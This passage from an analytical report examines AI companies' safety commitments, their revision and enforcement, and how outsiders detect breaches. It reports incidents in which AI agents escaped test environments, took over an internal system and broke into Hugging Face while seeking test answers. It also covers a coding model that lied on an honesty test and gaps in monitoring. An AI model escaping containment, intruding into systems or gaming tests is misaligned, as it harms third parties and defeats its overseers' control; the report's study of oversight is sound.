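Commercial incentives probably explain some of the pattern. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the US government. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69%, against 45% for the second, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a signature is better evidence of what a company was already doing than of what it changed. The study has no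 measurements from before 2023 to settle this. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they have done about it and whether they would have done it anyway.

### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

The promise that 16 companies made in Seoul in May 2024 was easier to check, because it was a promise to publish safety frameworks. The deadline was February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Compared with the Seoul signatories, the record is as follows:

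- Ten of the original 16 had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI.
- One of those ten, xAI, was six months late. It issued a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August.
- Six are missing from METR's list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developer Zhipu.
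- Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original 16, had also published frameworks.

METR could have missed a document, and some of the six may have internal rules. But unpublished rules would not fulfil a promise to publish, so absence from this list is stronger evidence of a broken promise than a zero in the White House study.

Publishing a framework does not by itself commit a company to much. METR compared the twelve frameworks and found that nine describe conditions for halting a release and eight describe conditions for halting a model's development. Those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI have no condition for halting development. All twelve explain how the company will update its policy.

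### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the September 2026 White House pact. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI had also signed the 2023 commitments, but xAI had not. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023, are not among the six.

In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) sets out the pact's four points and notes that they create no new regulatory requirements. The pact's original text contained no dates. Stan lists the deadlines that the companies agreed with a White House task force in December.

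| Point | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor a model's abilities and behaviour in training and use, and to ensure it does not hack into systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
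| External auditor | To have an independent outsider assess the controls | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the work and receive the reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The promise about hacking responds to incidents that developers had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents of their own.

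The pact had no announced means of enforcement and was only "morally binding", in Trump's words. The participants disagreed about how much it had settled. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. It also cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. With the public so doubtful, a company had an obvious reason to sign a document that required little of it and carried no penalty.

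Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's business and open to public verification. The 2026 pact is more precise than its predecessor because it sets deadlines, so anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But its terms are the same for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for OpenAI. It is weakest on verification. The signatories wrote that the controls and audits would give "each company, its customers, and the public" confidence in the technology, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Under the four points, however, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the companies do not promise to publish the findings.

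### Disputes over what a framework requires

A company can weaken its safety framework by interpreting it narrowly, without changing the text. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several disputes over such interpretations, drawn from the records of the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that tracks developers' safety policies.

The clearest case concerns xAI. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of such a model is arguably greater, because it acts on a computer instead of just answering questions.

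OpenAI's case depended on a disputed sentence in its framework. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. In Gallagher's reading, that rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment (behaviour the developer did not intend). OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, studied the text and found no ambiguity.

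Google's dispute was about whether a product was new. Its framework calls for fresh tests when an update brings a "material increase in performance". An updated "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the earlier evaluations applied because the mode ran on the older model. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

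The Midas Project campaigns against these companies' practices, and some of the ambiguities may be unintentional, since a company writing a rule in 2025 may well fail to foresee a product launched in 2026. But in every case the company that wanted to release the model also decided what its own rule meant, and no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

### How Anthropic rewrote its pause pledge

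Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. The company committed to put matching safeguards in place or pause if a model reached certain abilities. One threshold in version 2.2 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

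Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, drops the core commitment to pause development if the company cannot meet its safety requirements. Anthropic now sets itself public safety goals, reports on its progress towards them, and separately lists the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

Gallagher reports two reasons from inside the company. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

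Karnofsky's argument deserves to be taken seriously. Under the old policy, Anthropic measured its own models, and if it found that one had crossed a threshold, it might have to stop work while rivals carried on. The stricter the consequence, the more the company stood to gain from a reassuring result. If it breached the policy, it would do so by reading ambiguous tests optimistically, which outsiders can hardly detect, rather than by openly releasing a model the policy forbade. A softer rule may therefore produce more honest measurements.

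The critics accept much of this diagnosis. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Gallagher concludes that Anthropic's requirements were sound and failed because they applied to Anthropic alone, which implies that the law should bind every developer. Amodei also wants others to act. Basu describes him as having become, by September 2026, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. He and the critics disagree about what a company should do until the others are bound. Anthropic chose to keep competing without the pledge, but its critics think that dropping it signals to the rest of the industry that such promises are disposable.

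Anthropic could also have compromised by keeping the pledge and asking an independent evaluator to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. That would have reduced the pressure on its staff to find reassuring results, but it would not have addressed Kaplan's objection about competitors.

Anthropic made the change openly, so the detection probability was effectively one, and the company's risk was how much trust it would lose. The patient company from the previous section has $100 million a year in trust-dependent profit and saves $60 million by dropping a test. If it announces the change, it still comes out ahead as long as it loses less than about 7% of that profit each year. Customers may well punish an announced revision less than a secret breach, since the company has told them the truth, so rewriting an expensive commitment can be the cheapest way out of it.

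### Clauses that let a developer relax if a rival does

Even Anthropic's old pledge had an exception, in a footnote to version 2.2, that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous ability without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

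The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a similar clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a broader, less detailed clause under which the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

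OpenAI's clause constrains the company most, because it sets a minimum level of safeguards and requires a public announcement. Google's leaves the most discretion, since it specifies neither what would trigger the exception nor how the company would use it. All three clauses assume that a safeguard does little good if a rival's unprotected model is already available to criminals. That is plausible for some dangers, such as weapon instructions, where one chatbot's refusal protects few people if anyone can get the instructions from another. It is less plausible for accidents, because a second company whose models break out of their test environments harms additional people whatever the first company does.

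The clauses also make each company's promises depend on what the others do. One developer's lapse can release a second from its commitment, and a third can then use the second's lower standard as an excuse. Each company judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, often knowing little more about the rival than the public does.

### Should promises change as knowledge grows?

The general case for revising safety rules is strong. Companies had little experience of testing for dangerous abilities when they wrote the first frameworks, and METR notes that they planned to refine the frameworks as their evaluations and understanding of the risks improved. A threshold set in 2023 may measure the wrong thing. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whose views Gallagher summarises, argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists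 should take the lead.

This argument justifies changes that follow from new knowledge about danger or testing, such as replacing a threshold after finding that it predicted harm badly. Karnofsky's point partly qualifies, since Anthropic had learnt something about how its rule might distort its own measurements. Kaplan's does not, because competitors' actions are not evidence that a pause has become less useful for preventing an accident. Competition may still be a sound business reason for the change, or even a sound safety reason if one believes that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. But a company that relies on that defence should have to justify it separately.

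Outsiders can use the direction and timing of a revision to judge whether it reflects new knowledge or competitive pressure. Growing knowledge should tighten some rules and loosen others, while competitive pressure mostly loosens them. The AI Safety Index, a public rating of developers, has found that pledges weakened. A company that revises a threshold long before any of its models comes near it has probably learnt something, whereas a revision just before a release is more suspect. Neither direction nor timing is conclusive, because companies learn most about a danger when their models begin to approach it.

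### Laws that hold a company to its own words

A law can require a company to keep its promises while letting it choose what to promise. California took this approach in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect at the start of 2026. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks. It may change the framework but must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI places similar obligations on companies that sign it.

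In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the accusation. In September the Midas Project accused the company of at least three violations. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) explains the September complaint. In May OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that the law requires. The company promised in the framework to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model to one of three risk tiers for each kind, and each tier had its own safeguards.

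OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI assigned none of them a tier in any category. It did test them under its older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But that framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's own incidents had just brought to public attention.

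OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said that the newer document explains how its existing practices match particular legal requirements. The dispute is therefore over whether the company must carry out the assessments in the form it described or can do equivalent work under another name. The allegation is much easier to examine than most claims about a developer's conduct, because anyone can check whether the published system cards contain the tiers.

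No ruling or penalty on the September allegation appears to have become public by early December 2026. California has been investigating OpenAI over a different matter, the July cyberattack in which the company's experimental AI agents broke into Hugging Face. At the end of September, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* that it had served OpenAI with a subpoena, and said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws.

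The state sued on 16 November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The title page lists neither SB 53 nor the missing tiers among the grounds for the suit. The state's central allegations are that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under close monitoring, that these statements were misleading, and that the company failed to follow its own internal policies.

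OpenAI's spokesperson responded that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The state wants money and a court order to stop the risky activities. No court has yet tested its claims.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a similar power at the federal level. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in any industry, which may include false statements about safety testing. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. These are inquiries, not findings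 of wrongdoing. They also fit poorly with the White House's approach. Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models.

### The size of the penalty

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. If the Midas Project is right about three violations, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. Even if a court counted each of the four missing tiers as a separate violation for each of the three releases, the maximum would be $12 million. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

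For comparison, the impatient company in the previous section would run a $60 million test only if it faced a fine of at least $160 million, given a one-in-three chance of discovery. A $1 million fine by itself deters only small shortcuts. SB 53 may still influence a developer through the developer's reputation, because customers and investors are more likely to believe an official finding of a violation than a watchdog's accusation. The law also gives lawyers and safety staff inside the company a stronger argument for doing what the framework requires.

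OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### Do such laws reward vaguer promises?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write vague rules that are hard to break. The violations alleged in September could be alleged only because OpenAI had promised something specific, a numbered tier in each of four categories. If it had promised only to "consider relevant risks as appropriate", the Midas Project would have had no specific commitment to check the system cards against.

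Anthropic's response to SB 53 fits this prediction. It had endorsed the bill, but it didn't make its Responsible Scaling Policy the legally binding document. Shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic's detailed promises stayed in a voluntary document, which it rewrote two months later. OpenAI also keeps two documents, but it put its more exacting promise about loss of control in the one it wrote for the law. Two companies are too few to establish a general effect, but other developers' lawyers have probably noticed that OpenAI is the one now facing an allegation.

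Laws against deception close part of this gap. They apply to what a company tells the public in any document, so a false claim in a voluntary policy can bring legal trouble. But they also give companies a reason to be vague, because a court can only find a statement misleading if it is definite enough to be wrong. They also do little to stop a company from openly withdrawing a promise about its future conduct.

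In theory, the market could push the other way. A specific promise should earn more trust than a vague one, and the company that makes it would then earn the price premium that Klein and Leffler describe. This requires customers to read the frameworks closely enough to tell them apart, and to care about dangers that mostly threaten other people.

Legislators can also set minimum contents, as the European code does for risk tiers. Signatories must define the tiers in terms of what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches thresholds but leaves their substance to the company. Ball regards this freedom as a strength while the science is immature. Gallagher agrees that politicians shouldn't write technical standards, but objects to the companies writing them. She proposes an approach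 from US accounting, where a nonprofit board of experts, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the rules that auditors apply to every listed company.

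## How outsiders find out what a developer has done

A company that breaks a safety promise loses no trust until someone outside finds out, however carefully the company or a legislature worded the promise. Outsiders can learn of a breach through seven main channels, all of which have gaps.

| Channel | Who controls access | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own disclosure | The developer | Anything the developer leaves out or has not noticed |
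| Outside testing | The developer before release, nobody in particular afterwards | Training, unreleased models and tests that the developer skipped |
| Incident reports | The company that caused or suffered the incident | Near misses and incidents that nobody recognised |
| Employees | The developer, through confidentiality rules and limits on internal access | The work of other teams |
| Journalists | Their sources | Anything that no source will discuss |
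| Regulators | Legislators, who set the regulators' powers | Conduct outside the law, or that they don't know to ask about |
| Courts | Judges, once somebody sues | Conduct that nobody sues over, and evidence in cases that settle early |

### Models that stay inside the company

The largest gap concerns models that a developer uses but does not release. Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that only staff use may never have one. Outsiders cannot open an account to test it, and it has no customers to complain about it. It can still do harm. OpenAI attributes much of the activity in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to a research prototype that it never intended to release. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's reporting rules may not cover that prototype.

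Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that regulators can reach AI systems only through the developers' own reporting and cooperation. He compares this to a football team refereeing its own match, and points out that financial auditors, drug regulators and bank supervisors all examine the inside of what they oversee. His claim is slightly too strong, because a regulator or court can subpoena documents from an unwilling company, although somebody has to suspect a breach before they know what to demand.

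### How little developers publish about AI agents

Disclosure is also thin for products already on the market. The AI Agent Index, which a University of Cambridge team leads, covers 30 prominent AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as booking travel or processing invoices. The researchers relied on public information and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives the main results:

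- For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no internal safety results.
- For 23, it provided no data from third-party testing.
- Only four had a system card of their own.
- Developers had published known security incidents or concerns for only five.

The researchers judged 13 of the agents to have frontier levels of autonomy, but found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them. Agents that operate a web browser had the largest gaps, with 64% of safety information missing, compared with 43% for chat agents. Developers said far more about what their agents could do than about their safety.

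Many developers publish tests of the underlying language model, but Leon Staufer, who led the update, says those tests may not cover an agent's planning, tools and memory, which also affect its behaviour. As with the White House commitments, a missing result doesn't prove that the developer ran no test, and some developers may have published more since.

### How much corporate fraud stays hidden

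Nobody has measured what share of AI developers' breaches becomes known, because the hidden ones cannot be counted directly. Economists have the same difficulty with corporate fraud. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) got around it by studying the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001.

Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. All of them now needed a new auditor, who had good reason to look for problems that Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, were also looking for the next Enron among Andersen's former clients. The researchers used this sudden scrutiny as follows:

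1. They assumed that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies before the collapse. Earlier studies comparing the two groups support this.
2. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001. The companies had not expected the extra scrutiny, so it could not have deterred these frauds.
3. They divided the rate at which frauds came to light at other companies by the rate at Andersen's former clients.
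4. They treated the result as an upper limit on the share of frauds that comes to light in normal times, since even the extra scrutiny probably missed some.

Suppose each group contains 1,000 companies, and 10 frauds surface among the ordinary companies and 30 among Andersen's former clients. If the extra scrutiny found every fraud, each group had 30, and normal detection found 10 of them, or a third. If it found 60%, each group had 50, and normal detection found a fifth.

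The actual ratio depends on what counts as fraud. It was 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors exposed, 0.34 for corrections of accounts that went beyond clerical errors, and 0.47 for securities fraud in general. It was 0.52 for cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, took enforcement action over accounting. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. They infer that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

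These frauds are alleged, because the cases settled before any court ruled on whether the company intended to deceive. The method would also overestimate hidden fraud if Andersen's clients were less honest than other companies, or if suspicion of them led to more unfounded accusations.

The estimate applies only loosely to AI. Listed companies must publish audited accounts under common standards, and short sellers can make money by exposing false ones. Most safety promises aren't subject to any of these checks. A skipped test may also leave no record, whereas a false account leaves traces in a company's books. These differences suggest that a smaller share of AI developers' breaches comes to light than the estimate implies. On the other hand, there are only a few frontier developers, reporters watch them closely, and many of their employees care about safety. The developers' models can also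 cause damage that other people notice.

The figure is most useful as a reason not to assume that detection is likely. The patient company described earlier, which would lose a fifth of its trust-dependent profit if caught, keeps its promise only if the probability of detection is at least one in three. That is almost exactly the best estimate for corporate fraud. The company would skip the promised test at the lower end of that estimate's confidence interval and run it at the upper end.

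### Who exposes misconduct, and what they gain

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009; final version 2010), an earlier study by the same economists, examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The economists read about 800 news articles on each one to identify who first exposed it.

Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than the auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). The media exposed 13%, as did regulators outside the financial markets, such as industry regulators. Shareholders and law firms exposed only 3% each, though they might seem to have the most to gain. Employees, industry regulators and analysts come across relevant information in their normal work, whereas a lawyer or an SEC official has to go looking for it.

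Most of these people had little reputational incentive to speak up. Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who stayed silent, and did not clearly gain others. Financial analysts who exposed one were no more likely to be promoted, though they were less likely to be demoted. Journalists benefited most, since those who broke such a story were more likely to find a better job. They also concentrated on large cases. The media exposed 13% of the frauds, or 24% when frauds are weighted by the size of the resulting fines and settlements.

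Oversight by reputation therefore depends on information from people who may do little for their own reputations by providing it. If journalists treat AI as they treat corporate fraud, they will pursue a dramatic failure at a famous company but have less reason to investigate a skipped test or a small developer. Frontier AI also lacks an established industry regulator whose officials would find problems during routine work, so outsiders rely more on employees to report them.

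Employees have been an important source on OpenAI for years. In 2024 the Sun Journal carried a Washington Post report that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to rush through a new testing protocol so that GPT-4 Omni could launch in May. Its three sources stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. When current and former staff signed an open letter that year, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that it contained few specific allegations, possibly because agreements like those Vox had exposed barred the signers from saying more. Senator Schatz's office noted in a letter to OpenAI that the company required its suppliers to have whistleblower channels and strict policies against retaliation, and asked whether the company did the same.

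### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately turned off. Agents running on those models escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to the test. The chronology below comes mainly from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
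|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI's responders |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal system and shuts it down; the tests resume two days later | OpenAI's responders |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which shuts them out |
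| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | The public, but not whose model it was |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, including the signals from May and June | The public |

The public first heard about the intrusion from the victim, Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system had attacked it, but not which model was involved. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) noted in a letter to OpenAI that Hugging Face had already detected and disrupted the activity and begun investigating when OpenAI made contact. OpenAI might have discovered the break-in even without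 Hugging Face's announcement, because it found suspicious activity in its own systems. OpenAI also publicly named itself as the company responsible, information that Hugging Face had been unable to provide.

OpenAI went public within a day of making the connection, but three months passed between its team's first observations and their publication. The company conceded in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and said that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. If so, a sincere promise to disclose incidents would not have made the May events public any sooner, because the people who would have disclosed them didn't know there was an incident.

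OpenAI also let outside investigators into its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work there by two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another nonprofit. The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Their report covers events from 26 June to 13 July and focuses on the final week.

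Senator Blumenthal (2026) was less satisfied. In a letter to Sam Altman, he cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the investigation's terms and provided data on only one week. He also wrote that other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Those researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June and had cut off access. An investigation can be accurate about the period it covers and still miss related events outside it, and OpenAI had a large say in which period this one covered.

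Other incidents soon became public. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, listed two in a letter to OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute revealed on 4 August that agents using an OpenAI model took two unauthorised actions involving real accounts and services during its tests, and the evaluator Irregular identified a separate case. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also made their disclosures in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The companies may have searched their records more thoroughly after the first case, or found it less embarrassing to admit a problem that a rival had already admitted. Blumenthal also quoted an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

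At the end of September, the New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) described emails in which two employees told top executives, months before the intrusion, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the employees said that OpenAI had added no security protocols in response. The company told the newspaper that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

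The newspaper saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the employees gave the warnings, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards relies on the workers' account. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the outside investigation had made these warnings public. The public learned of them because employees were willing to talk to reporters without permission.

Officials have found it harder to get information by asking. Casar asked OpenAI for the agents' logs on 10 August. In a follow-up letter, Casar called the company's reply "insufficient" and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs. A single lawmaker's letter has no legal force. State attorneys general can do more. Axios reported that in August Alabama's office sent OpenAI a subpoena and others asked the company to preserve documents. California's suit, described in the previous section, could bring internal records into open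 court unless the parties settle first.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct involving several violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not describe the violations publicly or connect them to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

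The researchers gave their side in social media posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*:

- Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. He said that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
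- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter said that he had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

They also denied leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's newest model was to monitor.

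Outsiders cannot settle this dispute on the available evidence. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not discussing former employees, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. Both accounts could be partly true. The letter acknowledges that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during an unprecedented investigation, so an employee could have broken a rule, or what a manager thought was a rule, while trying to do the job properly.

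Whichever account is correct, the dismissals could make future breaches harder to detect, because employees who don't know what they may tell an outside evaluator have good reason to tell it less. The three said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, though there is no independent evidence of how widespread this fear is. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI should want such rules too if its account is right, since they would help prevent the misconduct it alleges.

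### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

Employees have reason to fear retaliation. In Dyck and colleagues' study of 216 frauds, 82% of the employees who had exposed one under their own names said they had lost their jobs, resigned under duress or seen their responsibilities change significantly. Employees stayed anonymous in 45% of the cases they exposed. Anonymity may not protect anyone at an AI company, where perhaps a dozen people know the result of a particular test.

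There is only weak evidence that the obvious remedy, a law against retaliation, works. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected whistleblowers at listed US companies, but Dyck and colleagues found no sign that this had any effect. Their data end in 2004, so they may have missed a slower effect.

They found stronger evidence that people expose more fraud when they are paid for it. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of the money recovered. Such claims are common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. The successful claimants in the sample collected an average of $46.7 million.

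California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, takes the weaker approach of protecting whistleblowers without rewarding them. It bans retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a violation of the act or a serious danger to public safety. It also requires large frontier developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Even if the act paid whistleblowers 30% of its maximum penalty, they would receive $300,000 per violation, which may be less than a senior researcher would lose by leaving.

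The protection also applies mainly to reports to the authorities or to people inside the company with power to act. It does not clearly cover an employee who talks to an outside evaluator, as Korbak did, or to a newspaper. Covering these employees would protect more of the people who actually supply information. Developers would object, with some justification, that it could also protect careless handling of trade secrets or of details that help criminals. A list of approved evaluators with their own duty of confidentiality would partly address that objection.

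### Compulsory incident reports

As Avin and colleagues observed, voluntary reporting puts a candid company at a disadvantage because its rivals can stay silent. A legal duty to report removes some of that disadvantage because it applies to every company. Evidence from corporate fraud is somewhat encouraging. In October 2002, US auditing rules gave accountants more responsibility for finding fraud, and the share of frauds that auditors brought to light then rose from 6% to 24%. The Enron scandal had also made auditors more cautious, so the rules may not explain the whole increase.

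SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which makes the law one of the few ways outsiders can learn about unreleased models. The public does not see the individual reports.

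The definition of an incident limits what the duty covers. Under the original text, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it would have had to qualify another way, for example as a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The deadline also runs from discovery, so it gives companies no reason to look harder for incidents. OpenAI's responders saw the warning signs in June but did not recognise them as part of something serious, and a 15-day limit would not have changed that. A duty to report near misses, such as any unauthorised escape from a test environment, would have covered the events of May. It would also produce many minor reports, so the receiving office would need staff who could pick out the important ones.

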